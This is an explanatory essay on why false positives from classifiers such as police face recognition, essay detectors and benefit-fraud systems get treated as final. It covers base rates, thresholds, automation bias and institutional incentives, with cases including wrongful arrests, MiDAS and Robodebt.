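# Why false positives from machine-learning systems are treated as final, and how people can challenge them

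## What a positive result from a classifier means

A classifier is a computer program that learns from examples to sort new cases into classes, such as "match" and "no match". Police forces use classifiers to compare faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people, universities use them to detect machine-written essays, and online platforms use them to find abusive accounts. A positive result, or flag, means that the program has put a person or item into the class its users are looking for. A flag is a statistical judgement and can be wrong. A false positive is a flag on a case that does not belong in that class, such as the face of someone who is not wanted or an essay that a student wrote.

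People decide what happens after a classifier flags someone. A police officer can treat the flag as an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further enquiry but not an arrest or a penalty. An officer, a teacher or a company can also treat it as a verdict and act as if the matter were settled. Someone who wants to challenge that verdict has to find a person with the power to review the evidence, and may not find one. The dispute over why this happens is partly about a few numbers that are easy to misread.

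### From a score to a flag

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how face recognition works in a briefing on police use. The software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which measures how closely the two templates match. Some British police systems disregard any score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cut-off is called the threshold, and the system raises a flag only when a score reaches it. A detector of machine-written text also computes a score, from features of the text, and somebody has chosen the threshold at which it raises a flag.

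Choosing the threshold means trading one kind of error for another, because true cases tend to score higher than innocent ones but the two ranges overlap. A wanted man in bad light may score lower than a passer-by who resembles somebody on the list. If the operator lowers the threshold to miss fewer wanted people, the system also flags more innocent people. A better classifier or a sharper image can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

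The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures the trade-off between missing the right person and returning a false candidate. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that police then used to search the Police National Database. Its staff ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among some 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was not. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software also returned a candidate when the person was not among the reference images. At a threshold of 0.9, the false candidates disappeared, and the share of people correctly found fell to 91.9%. At 0.8, false candidates appeared in 0.04% of searches on white subjects, 4.0% on Asian subjects and 5.5% on Black subjects, with 9.9% for Black women. Using the same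 threshold for everybody can therefore expose some groups to a much higher risk of a false match.

A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the false positive rate. When NIST, the US standards institute, tested an older algorithm, lowering the threshold from 3.358 to 2.987 raised the share of searches on white men that gave false positives from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 10.

### Error rates and base rates

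The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. They differ because precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened cases that have the property the system is meant to detect.

Write π for the base rate, t for the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and f for the false positive rate. Out of any batch of cases, a fraction π has the property, and the classifier catches t of those, which gives πt correct flags per case screened. The remaining fraction, 1 − π, is innocent, and the classifier flags f of it, which gives (1 − π)f false flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

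precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A university might run 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of machine-written work and flags 1% of honest work. If 5% of the essays are machine-written, the detector catches 450 of those 500. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 honest essays, so 95 of its 545 flags are false. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | Machine-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
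|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The detector and an honest student's 1% risk of being flagged are the same in every row, but the chance that a flagged student cheated changes with the base rate. A teacher who hears "1% false positives" and infers a 99% chance that the flagged student cheated has confused the share of honest essays that get flagged with the share of flagged essays that are honest. At a base rate of 1%, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

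The university does not know which row it is in, because it does not know what share of its essays are machine-written. A teacher therefore cannot tell from the maker's error rates alone, even if they are accurate, how far to trust a flag. A stricter threshold would make flags more reliable. If it cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the share of cases caught to 70%, then at a base rate of 1% the detector would raise about 70 correct flags and 10 false ones. The university would miss 20 more cheats and spare about 89 honest students from a false flag. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is for the university to decide, not the software's makers.

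### One trial, two error rates

In 2026 police in Western Australia ran a trial of live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with an alert list of people the police are looking for. According to the final figures on Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments between 22 June and 31 October. They generated 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The police give the error rate as 0.00065%.

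That percentage is nine divided by the number of faces scanned. Nine divided by the number of alerts is 3.1%. The gap was just as wide in the interim figures after three months. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 8 errors from 905,117 faces and 209 alerts, which is 0.0009% of faces or 3.8% of alerts.

Both percentages are correct. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the error rate per face scanned, about one in 153,000, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the error rate per alert, about one in 32. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, calls on police to publish both figures and the interventions that followed, which seems a modest request.

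The trial also shows that when the base rate is low, precision depends heavily on a low false positive rate. The 283 correct alerts amount to one face in about 4,900. If the system had the essay detector's false positive rate of 1%, it would have produced about 13,800 false alerts from the same crowds alongside the 283 correct ones, giving a precision of 2%.

Police have worked with precision that poor. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of the 2,632 alerts that South Wales Police received were incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. By 2022 the force's count of incorrect alerts had dropped to zero. London's Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts among 2,077 in 2024–25, or about 0.5% of alerts, according to POST, whose briefing gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. Police no longer run the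 system that produced the Cardiff figures, so those figures don't show how accurate current systems are.

Civil liberties groups have also criticised the Australian percentage, on different grounds. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who objects to dividing the errors by all faces. He says the true error rate will be known only after the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. His objection to the denominator is reasonable, but his alternative measures how often arrests fail to lead to convictions, not how often the camera misidentifies people. A court can acquit a man of breaching bail without finding that the camera mistook him for somebody else.

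Judging whether a flag is right or wrong requires ground truth, meaning an independently established fact. For a live facial recognition alert, that fact is the person's identity, which an officer can often establish in a short conversation. This makes street alerts unusually easy to check, whereas a teacher with a flagged essay has no equivalent of an identity card to show whether the student wrote it.

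The figures do not count the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, so nobody can work out from them what share of true cases the system caught.

### Searching a database

The risk of a false match depends on the length of the list as well as the quality of the software. A search compares the face with every photograph on the list, and each comparison could produce a false match. If a comparison between two different people clears the threshold with probability p, a search of N photographs of other people produces Np false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small.

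The National Physical Laboratory applied this rule in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Volunteers had walked past cameras during police deployments, and the laboratory ran the footage against watchlists that included their photographs. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised them 89% of the time. The laboratory estimates that about 1 in 57,000 people not on the watchlist would set off a false alert if it held 1,800 photographs, and about 1 in 5,700 if it held 18,000. Both estimates are based on little data, because the laboratory scaled them down from a list of 180,000 photographs, on which only three volunteers set off a false alert.

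Police lists vary in size by far more than tenfold. The Western Australian alert list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. A Florida face database open to 221 agencies holds about 15 million police mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of the Australian list would produce 0.004 false matches on average, and a search of the Florida database would produce 40.

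One in a million is an assumption, but not a wild one, though good software with a strict threshold does much better. The 5.5% rate for Black subjects in the laboratory's 2025 test, against 180,000 images, comes to roughly one false match in three million comparisons. Poor images make false matches more likely, and *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that systems with near-perfect accuracy on good photographs can have false positive rates above 20% on bad ones.

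When detectives start from a security-camera still, the person they are looking for is unknown and may not be in the database, whereas a live alert list holds people whom the police already know and want. If the person is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong, however good the software, and without a threshold the search will return candidates anyway. Grother's 2025 slides on how such searches work show a ranked list of eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A reviewer may look at all eight, or only at the one above a threshold of 3.0. First place on such a list means only that this face looked more like the image than the other faces in the database did, and the right face may not have been among them.

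A larger database is also more likely to contain a close lookalike, who can mislead witnesses as well as software. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026) studied line-ups that include the top-ranked image from a search when that image shows the wrong person. Witnesses were more likely to identify the wrong person when the database was larger, and more confident when they did. A witness's identification of the software's candidate is therefore weak confirmation, because the software chose that candidate for resembling the suspect.

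Researchers are looking for ways to tell when the person in the image is not in the database. Most earlier methods looked for a suitable threshold, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), which proposes using the top candidate's other photographs in the database. If the candidate is the person in the image, those photographs should also rank high, whereas a chance lookalike's may be scattered down the list. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* relies on agreement between different face-matching programs, on the reasoning that each will tend to return a different stranger when the right person is absent.

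### What a "93% match" means

WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* reports that a Florida database search wrongly returned Robert Dillon as a "93% match" for a suspect. A similarity score measures resemblance on the software's own scale, so the result did not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the suspect. These scales differ widely: South Wales Police set their threshold at 0.64, the laboratory tested one product at 55, and the top score on Grother's slide is 3.142. Nobody would mistake 3.142 for a probability, but a percentage sign makes that mistake easier without adding any information about identity.

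No fixed conversion from score to probability would work, because the probability depends partly on how many photographs are searched. Suppose a stranger's photograph reaches a score of 93 once in a million comparisons, the right man's photograph reaches it nine times in ten, and there is an even chance he is in the database. A search of 4,000 photographs then yields on average 0.45 correct matches and 0.004 false ones, so a candidate who reaches 93 is the right man about 99% of the time. A search of 40 million with the same software yields on average 0.45 correct matches and 40 false ones, so a candidate with the same score has roughly a 1% chance of being the right man.

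The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which maintains the Florida database, says that the database's results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently. That is the right way to read the results, given the arithmetic.

### Error, action and reversal

The software can make an error, someone can act on it, and the person affected can be unable to get the resulting decision reversed. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Better software and stricter thresholds reduce errors, rules and training affect how officials respond to a positive result, and only someone with the authority to cancel a decision can reverse it.

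Police do not always act on a false alert or treat it as proof of guilt. Infobae reports that Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine wrong alerts ended in an arrest and each led to a conversation and some questions. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the live system in London wrongly flagged 10 people, and that police did not stop four of them and arrested none. Being questioned in the street because of a computer's mistake is still a harm, as Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre objected in response to the Perth figures.

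Police rules generally require officers to observe this distinction. Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) states that a live alert "does not constitute identification" and that a trained operator and a second officer must both confirm it before anyone acts. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that results from searches of Britain's national database are intelligence, not evidence, and that investigators must always look for corroboration. These documents set out what officers should do, but they don't show whether busy officers follow the rules when a photograph looks persuasive.

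The same paperwork contains much less about reversing a wrong result. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) refers to complaint and review mechanisms for people who believe the system has harmed them. It also records the force's view that the police are exempt from the state's privacy principle on access and correction. If that view is right, someone the cameras wrongly flagged can complain to the police but cannot use that principle to see the record of the alert or have it corrected.

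## First view: people defer to the machine

Police rules in Britain and Western Australia tell officers to check a face match before acting on it, but officers sometimes act without checking. One explanation is that people tend to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. On this view, officers, teachers and doctors treat a false positive as final because they are convinced too early, and they need not be acting in bad faith. A rule requiring corroboration does little good, because someone who already believes the machine will treat corroboration as a formality.

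Laboratory experiments have found that people defer to machines even when they have nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and that experts defer even when they know the machine is fallible. Both findings are what we would expect if deference comes from the way people handle advice.

### How deference happens

Deference begins when people with several tasks pay the least attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. A detective with thirty open cases who gets a name from a face search can treat the suspect's identity as settled and move on to the paperwork.

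People are more likely to defer to a reliable machine, because checking it rarely reveals an error. In London, about one live alert in 200 is false, so an officer who has dealt with 20 of them has about a nine in ten chance of never having seen a false one. That officer has good reason to trust live alerts, but may also come to trust searches that compare a blurred image with millions of photographs, where a false match is far more likely.

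The machine's answer then changes what the person looks for. The detective had been asking who could have committed the crime, but after the search asks whether this particular man did, and starts by comparing his photograph with the security camera image. The two are bound to look alike, since the software selected him for that reason. Leads that point towards somebody else no longer seem worth following.

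Finally, the person discounts contrary evidence. A suspect might say he was in another city. If he had become a suspect some other way, the detective might call his employer to check. But a detective who believes the software has identified him dismisses the denial as what a guilty man would say. This reasoning feels sound because guilty men do say such things.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make when they defer to a machine. False positives cause harm through errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong alert, as when police arrest a man whom the software misidentified. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer lets a wanted man pass after a camera fails to recognise him.

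### The flight experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right.

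On a few occasions the aid gave no warning when a gauge called for a response. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with the aid to 59%. On other occasions the aid gave a wrong recommendation, and students followed it about 65% of the time even though the gauges on their screens showed the correct reading. These figures cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they do not show that people are generally better off without such aids.

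In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers tested whether holding people responsible would help. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The researchers traced omissions to lapses of vigilance. They traced errors of commission partly to students failing to take in the other information and partly to students believing that the aid's judgement was better than their own.

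Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling them they would be held to account made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the comparison was made after the fact, and those pilots may just be more careful people. One scenario included a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots who shut down the engine tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared. A detective could make the same mistake and sincerely report supporting evidence that did not exist.

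### Attention or a lowered standard

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They argued that people neglect to check a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

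An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supports them. Participants who had other tasks to do while monitoring an automated system caught 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants missed very few failures. But inattention doesn't fully explain this deference, because Parasuraman and Manzey also describe participants who looked at the readings that contradicted the machine's advice and still followed the advice.

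Face comparison may work through a different mechanism. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label saying that a computer, or another person, had already judged the faces the same or different, while others saw no label. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the response scale.

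Someone comparing faces may be worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, or may require less likeness before calling a pair a match. Howard and colleagues then separated these two effects. They found that the labels did not make the volunteers worse at telling pairs apart, but did change how much likeness they required.

A reviewer's standard for accepting a match works like a classifier's threshold: lowering it makes her accept more true pairs and more false ones. Suppose she correctly accepts 84% of true pairs and wrongly accepts 16% of pairs of strangers, and that perceived likeness follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. If a "match" label lowers her standard by half a standard deviation, she accepts 93% of true pairs and 31% of pairs of strangers. She is now almost twice as likely to confirm a false match. Telling her to look harder would not help much, because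 her eyesight and diligence have not changed.

Another of their findings complicates the simplest version of this view. Volunteers trusted a person's ability to identify faces more than a computer's, but a label influenced them equally whether it was said to come from a person or a computer. If that holds in police stations, officers defer to any earlier decision about identity, and the machine matters mainly because it now supplies so many of those decisions.

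### Advice from current AI systems

People defer to chatbots as well as to cockpit warnings. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice. The trial was small, and chatbots have improved since. Better advice would give doctors fewer errors to follow, but if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, it would also give them less reason to check.

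People also defer more when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants review an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A detective who rejects a face match faces much more work than relabelling an item, because the case no longer has a suspect.

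### Robert Dillon

The police investigation of Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom a database search returned as a "93% match", shows each stage of deference outside the laboratory. Dillon is a crabber who lives in Fort Myers. A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photographs of the man through the face recognition system. Most of what follows comes from the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The ACLU represents Dillon in a suit against three police agencies, so this is his side's account.

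After the search returned Dillon, a restaurant employee picked his photograph out of a line-up. This was weak confirmation, because the search had already selected him for looking like the suspect. Jacksonville Beach police used the search result and the line-up to obtain an arrest warrant.

The police already had better evidence, and it suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. A McDonald's employee had said that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours' drive away. He had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, which they could have tested by finding out where he was on the day of the crime. A search of automatic number plate readers found no trace of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime.

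None of these facts is conclusive by itself, since Dillon could have been lying or travelled in somebody else's car. Together, though, they made it very unlikely that he was the restaurant's regular customer, and establishing his whereabouts could have settled the matter before his arrest. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), the face match was the main evidence police used against his alibi. They should have used the alibi to check the match instead.

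Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond, and lost income during months of prosecution. The prosecutor dropped the charges, and the authorities have wiped the record of the arrest. His mugshot is still online, and the ACLU says no police agency has apologised.

Automation bias explains less well why police would have kept the contrary evidence from the court that issued the warrant, as Dillon's lawyers say they did. An officer who was sure of the match might have left the evidence out because it no longer seemed relevant, but automation bias would not explain leaving it out because it would weaken the application. A court has yet to decide what the officers knew and intended.

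### Kimberlee Williams

Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, describe how several people handled the face match to Kimberlee Williams before any detective acted on it. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. A subscriber ran the image through face recognition software and replied with the name and photograph of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

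The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how. He wrote to police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation. Detectives in those two counties could not have known from this how uncertain the identification was. The message looked like another police force's finding, and Howard and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a finding would sway them as much as a computer's.

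The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not find out whether Williams had been in Maryland, though she had social media posts from the period tagged to Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and nobody investigated that name. This resembles an error of omission, since the detectives already had a suspect and so no longer had a reason to look for another.

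In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards ran a routine identity check, found the Maryland warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail in the two states before prosecutors dropped the last charges, and she lost her job.

The attention account fits this case less well. The students in the flight task had seconds to respond, whereas almost eighteen months passed between the frauds and Williams's arrest. The detectives had time to check, though a heavy caseload may have kept them from doing so. A lower standard for judging likeness and a narrower search explain their conduct better than a momentary lapse does.

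### A number plate in Toledo

In 2024, an automatic number-plate reader in Toledo, Ohio, misread one digit of a driver's plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Police stopped him at gunpoint, and a police dog bit him. The officers could have discovered the mistake just by comparing the plate in the alert with the one on the vehicle in front of them.

Officers in Perth and London resolved false face alerts with a conversation, so people often do make a check when it is easy. An alert about a stolen vehicle may be different because it warns of danger. Officers who expect a car thief will watch the driver's hands and give little attention to the plate, which they believe the machine has already read.

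### Fifteen arrests and twenty-three departments

Dillon and Williams are on the ACLU's list of people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. The list had 14 names in April 2026, and by 10 June the count was 15. The arrests on the April list took place from 2019 to 2025, at one to three a year.

Several of these people differed visibly from the person in the image. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos, that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to another man. As in the flight task, the people responsible for the decision went ahead even though contrary evidence was available.

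When Detroit police faced a lawsuit over one of the early arrests, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake. A list of 15 wrongful arrests does not refute them, because American police run a great many face searches. The list leaves out every case in which officers checked the result properly, or skipped the check and happened to have the right person.

The Washington Post has stronger evidence. For *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), its reporters obtained records from 23 police departments that kept detailed information on their use of face recognition. In 15 of them, across 12 states, officers had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these departments had policies requiring corroboration. Officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one police report and wrote in another that the software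 had identified a suspect "immediately and unquestionably".

The reporters looked for missing corroboration as well as innocent people, so their review includes cases of deference whether or not the software was right. It also shows that the behaviour was not confined to one or two careless forces. But a department counts among the 15 whether its officers skipped the check once or every week, and departments that keep detailed records may differ from those that don't.

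### What British inspectors found

The most systematic look at the problem comes from England and Wales, where police run more than 300,000 searches a year with retrospective face recognition, which compares a still image with a database. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in the spring of 2026. Its report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence and required further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report's finding that, in a small number of cases, officers had relied on the technology so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

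Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of Police National Database users that was published alongside the report. About a third of the 779 respondents were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The respondents were 13% of eligible users and may know more or less than the rest.

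Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, goes further and says that some officers treat the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. A similarity score is not a probability, so by using that phrase the group repeats part of the misunderstanding it complains about. The group also cites the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours after a face search wrongly flagged him. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* says he was accused of a burglary in a town he had never visited.

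It is not clear how much of this is automation bias. Some officers may never have learned that a match is only a lead, which a short course could correct. But if an officer knows the rule and is convinced by the photograph anyway, that is the problem Parasuraman and Manzey describe, and they think training cannot cure it. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* partly supports the first explanation, because it associates the poor understanding with less experienced investigators. LBC quotes the report as saying that experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate.

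Investigators can understand a rule without following it, and most of the American departments in the Post's review had the right rule in writing. Biometric Update notes that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, so the matches go disproportionately to the people who most need the training. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for Britain's police chiefs, accepts that matches are leads and that investigators must make further checks. She says work to strengthen training and oversight is under way.

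### How often officers defer

The experiments show that people defer to wrong advice under controlled conditions, and the cases show that police officers sometimes do so with terrible results. Neither shows how often this happens in ordinary police work. To measure that, somebody would have to sample face matches, record what officers did to check each one, and find out which matches were correct. Laboratory rates are a poor substitute because experimenters plant errors often enough to study them, and participants' decisions can't send anyone to jail.

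The figure cannot be calculated from the known cases either, because some take years to come to light and others probably never do. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until 2026. If other cases take as long to surface, the count for recent years will rise. An innocent person whom a detective ruled out after a phone call will probably never learn that the software produced their name.

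Audits by British police forces could provide some of the missing information. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its records of retrospective searches. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC, two forces in England and Wales audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the Police National Database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none at all.

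## Second view: institutions gain from treating a flag as final

Most police forces in England and Wales did not complete the required audit of their face searches. A force that skips the audit saves staff time and never learns how many of its matches were wrong. Automation bias explains this poorly, since deciding whether to appoint an auditor doesn't involve judging a match.

On this view, institutions treat flags as final more because of incentives than because they trust the system. An institution that checks its flags pays for the checking, while a false positive mostly harms somebody outside the institution. Managers can therefore prefer to treat flags as final even if they know that many are wrong. Some managers may also trust the system, and the savings may make it easy for them to do so.

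### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose that one in five of a benefits agency's fraud flags is wrong. Checking a flag takes an hour of staff time, which costs $40, and would expose any mistake. A false accusation costs the accused person $2,000, but it costs the agency only $50 on average, because most people never complain. Each check therefore saves the agency an average of $10 (a fifth of $50), which is less than the $40 it costs. It saves the agency and the accused together an average of $410 (a fifth of $2,050). The agency is better off not checking, even though its managers know exactly how often the flags are wrong.

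More generally, let q be the share of flags that are wrong, c the cost of a check that catches every mistake, a the cost of a mistake to the agency, and p its cost to the person. The agency gains from checking only if qa is greater than c, but the agency and the person together gain if q(a + p) is greater than c. The larger p is compared with a, the more often an agency will skip checks that it ought to make. If the agency keeps money that it wrongly collects, a can be negative, and then the agency loses by checking, however high the error rate is.

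Few managers do this calculation, but budgeting has a similar effect because an agency's accounts include staff time but not the rent money a claimant loses.

### Who answers for it

An agency that ignored its mistakes would still be in trouble if the people it harmed could reach whoever was responsible. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes how organisations come to prevent that contact. In what he calls an accountability sink, the person affected by a decision can speak only to someone with no power to change it, and those with that power never hear the complaint. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant did not write the policy and the managers who did are not there to hear the complaint.

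A flag can have the same effect. The caseworker tells the claimant that the system raised it, the managers say caseworkers are free to use their judgement, and the supplier says its customer chose the threshold. All of them may be telling the truth, but the claimant still has nobody to persuade.

If the failure becomes a public scandal, somebody usually does take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the blame often falls on the human operator closest to the machine, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the people at the controls received much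 of the blame.

Police rules that require an officer to confirm every face match could turn that officer into a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's errors despite having little control over it. The officer's review protects the public if the officer has the time and training to reject wrong matches, but otherwise it mainly gives the force somebody to discipline.

### Who has to prove it, and with what

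Somebody who makes an accusation normally has to support it with evidence. An institution can reverse this by presenting a flag as proof and asking the accused person to disprove it. The person may need payslips from a job that ended five years ago, or proof that they were at home on a particular day. People who don't reply lose by default, even if the letter went to an old address.

Secrecy makes the task even harder. *Fingerprints of Injustice* (Butler, 2025) discusses TrueAllele, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA and has identified defendants in nearly 1,000 American criminal cases. Its maker has faced constant criticism for withholding the source code. Companies that sell such programs argue that disclosure would give away trade secrets and that defence teams would struggle to understand the code. Courts have generally admitted the results without the source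 code.

The company has a commercial reason to keep its code secret, since a competitor could copy it. But secrecy also stops defence experts from inspecting the code, where they might find an error. The prosecutor benefits from this without personally hiding anything. Calling a human expert to present the result may not help much. Andrea Roth warns in *Machine Testimony* that experts who merely repeat a machine's output can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while no one examines the machine.

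### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated certain discrepancies as possible fraud. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. One method spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so a woman who claimed benefits while out of work in January and started a job in February could appear to have earned wages in January and hidden them.

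The agency sent these claimants a questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. If no answer arrived, the system could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

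*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Robert Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports the results of the state's later review. Between October 2013 and September 2015, the system made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the lower error rate does not show how many errors they caught.

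MiDAS looked like a success in the agency's own accounts. Charette reports that it found about five times as many suspected frauds as the old system, and that the state's income from penalties rose from about $3 million to $69 million in little over a year. The agency also reduced its staff by about a third. In terms of the earlier calculation, it was spending less on checks and earning money from its mistakes. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the seizures, seven years after it stopped making the automatic findings.

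### Australia's averaged incomes

An Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, popularly known as Robodebt, also relied on fixed rules. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The method is accurate only for people whose income never changes, and the people who claim unemployment benefits are those who move in and out of work.

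Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a discrepancy would often ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the benefit recipient instead, and used the average if she did not supply them. The cases were no easier to investigate, but passing the work to the people it accused saved the department so much labour that it could go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

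The government had also included more than A$1 billion of expected savings in its 2015 budget. Checking each debt carefully would have taken staff time and reduced the savings that ministers had already announced.

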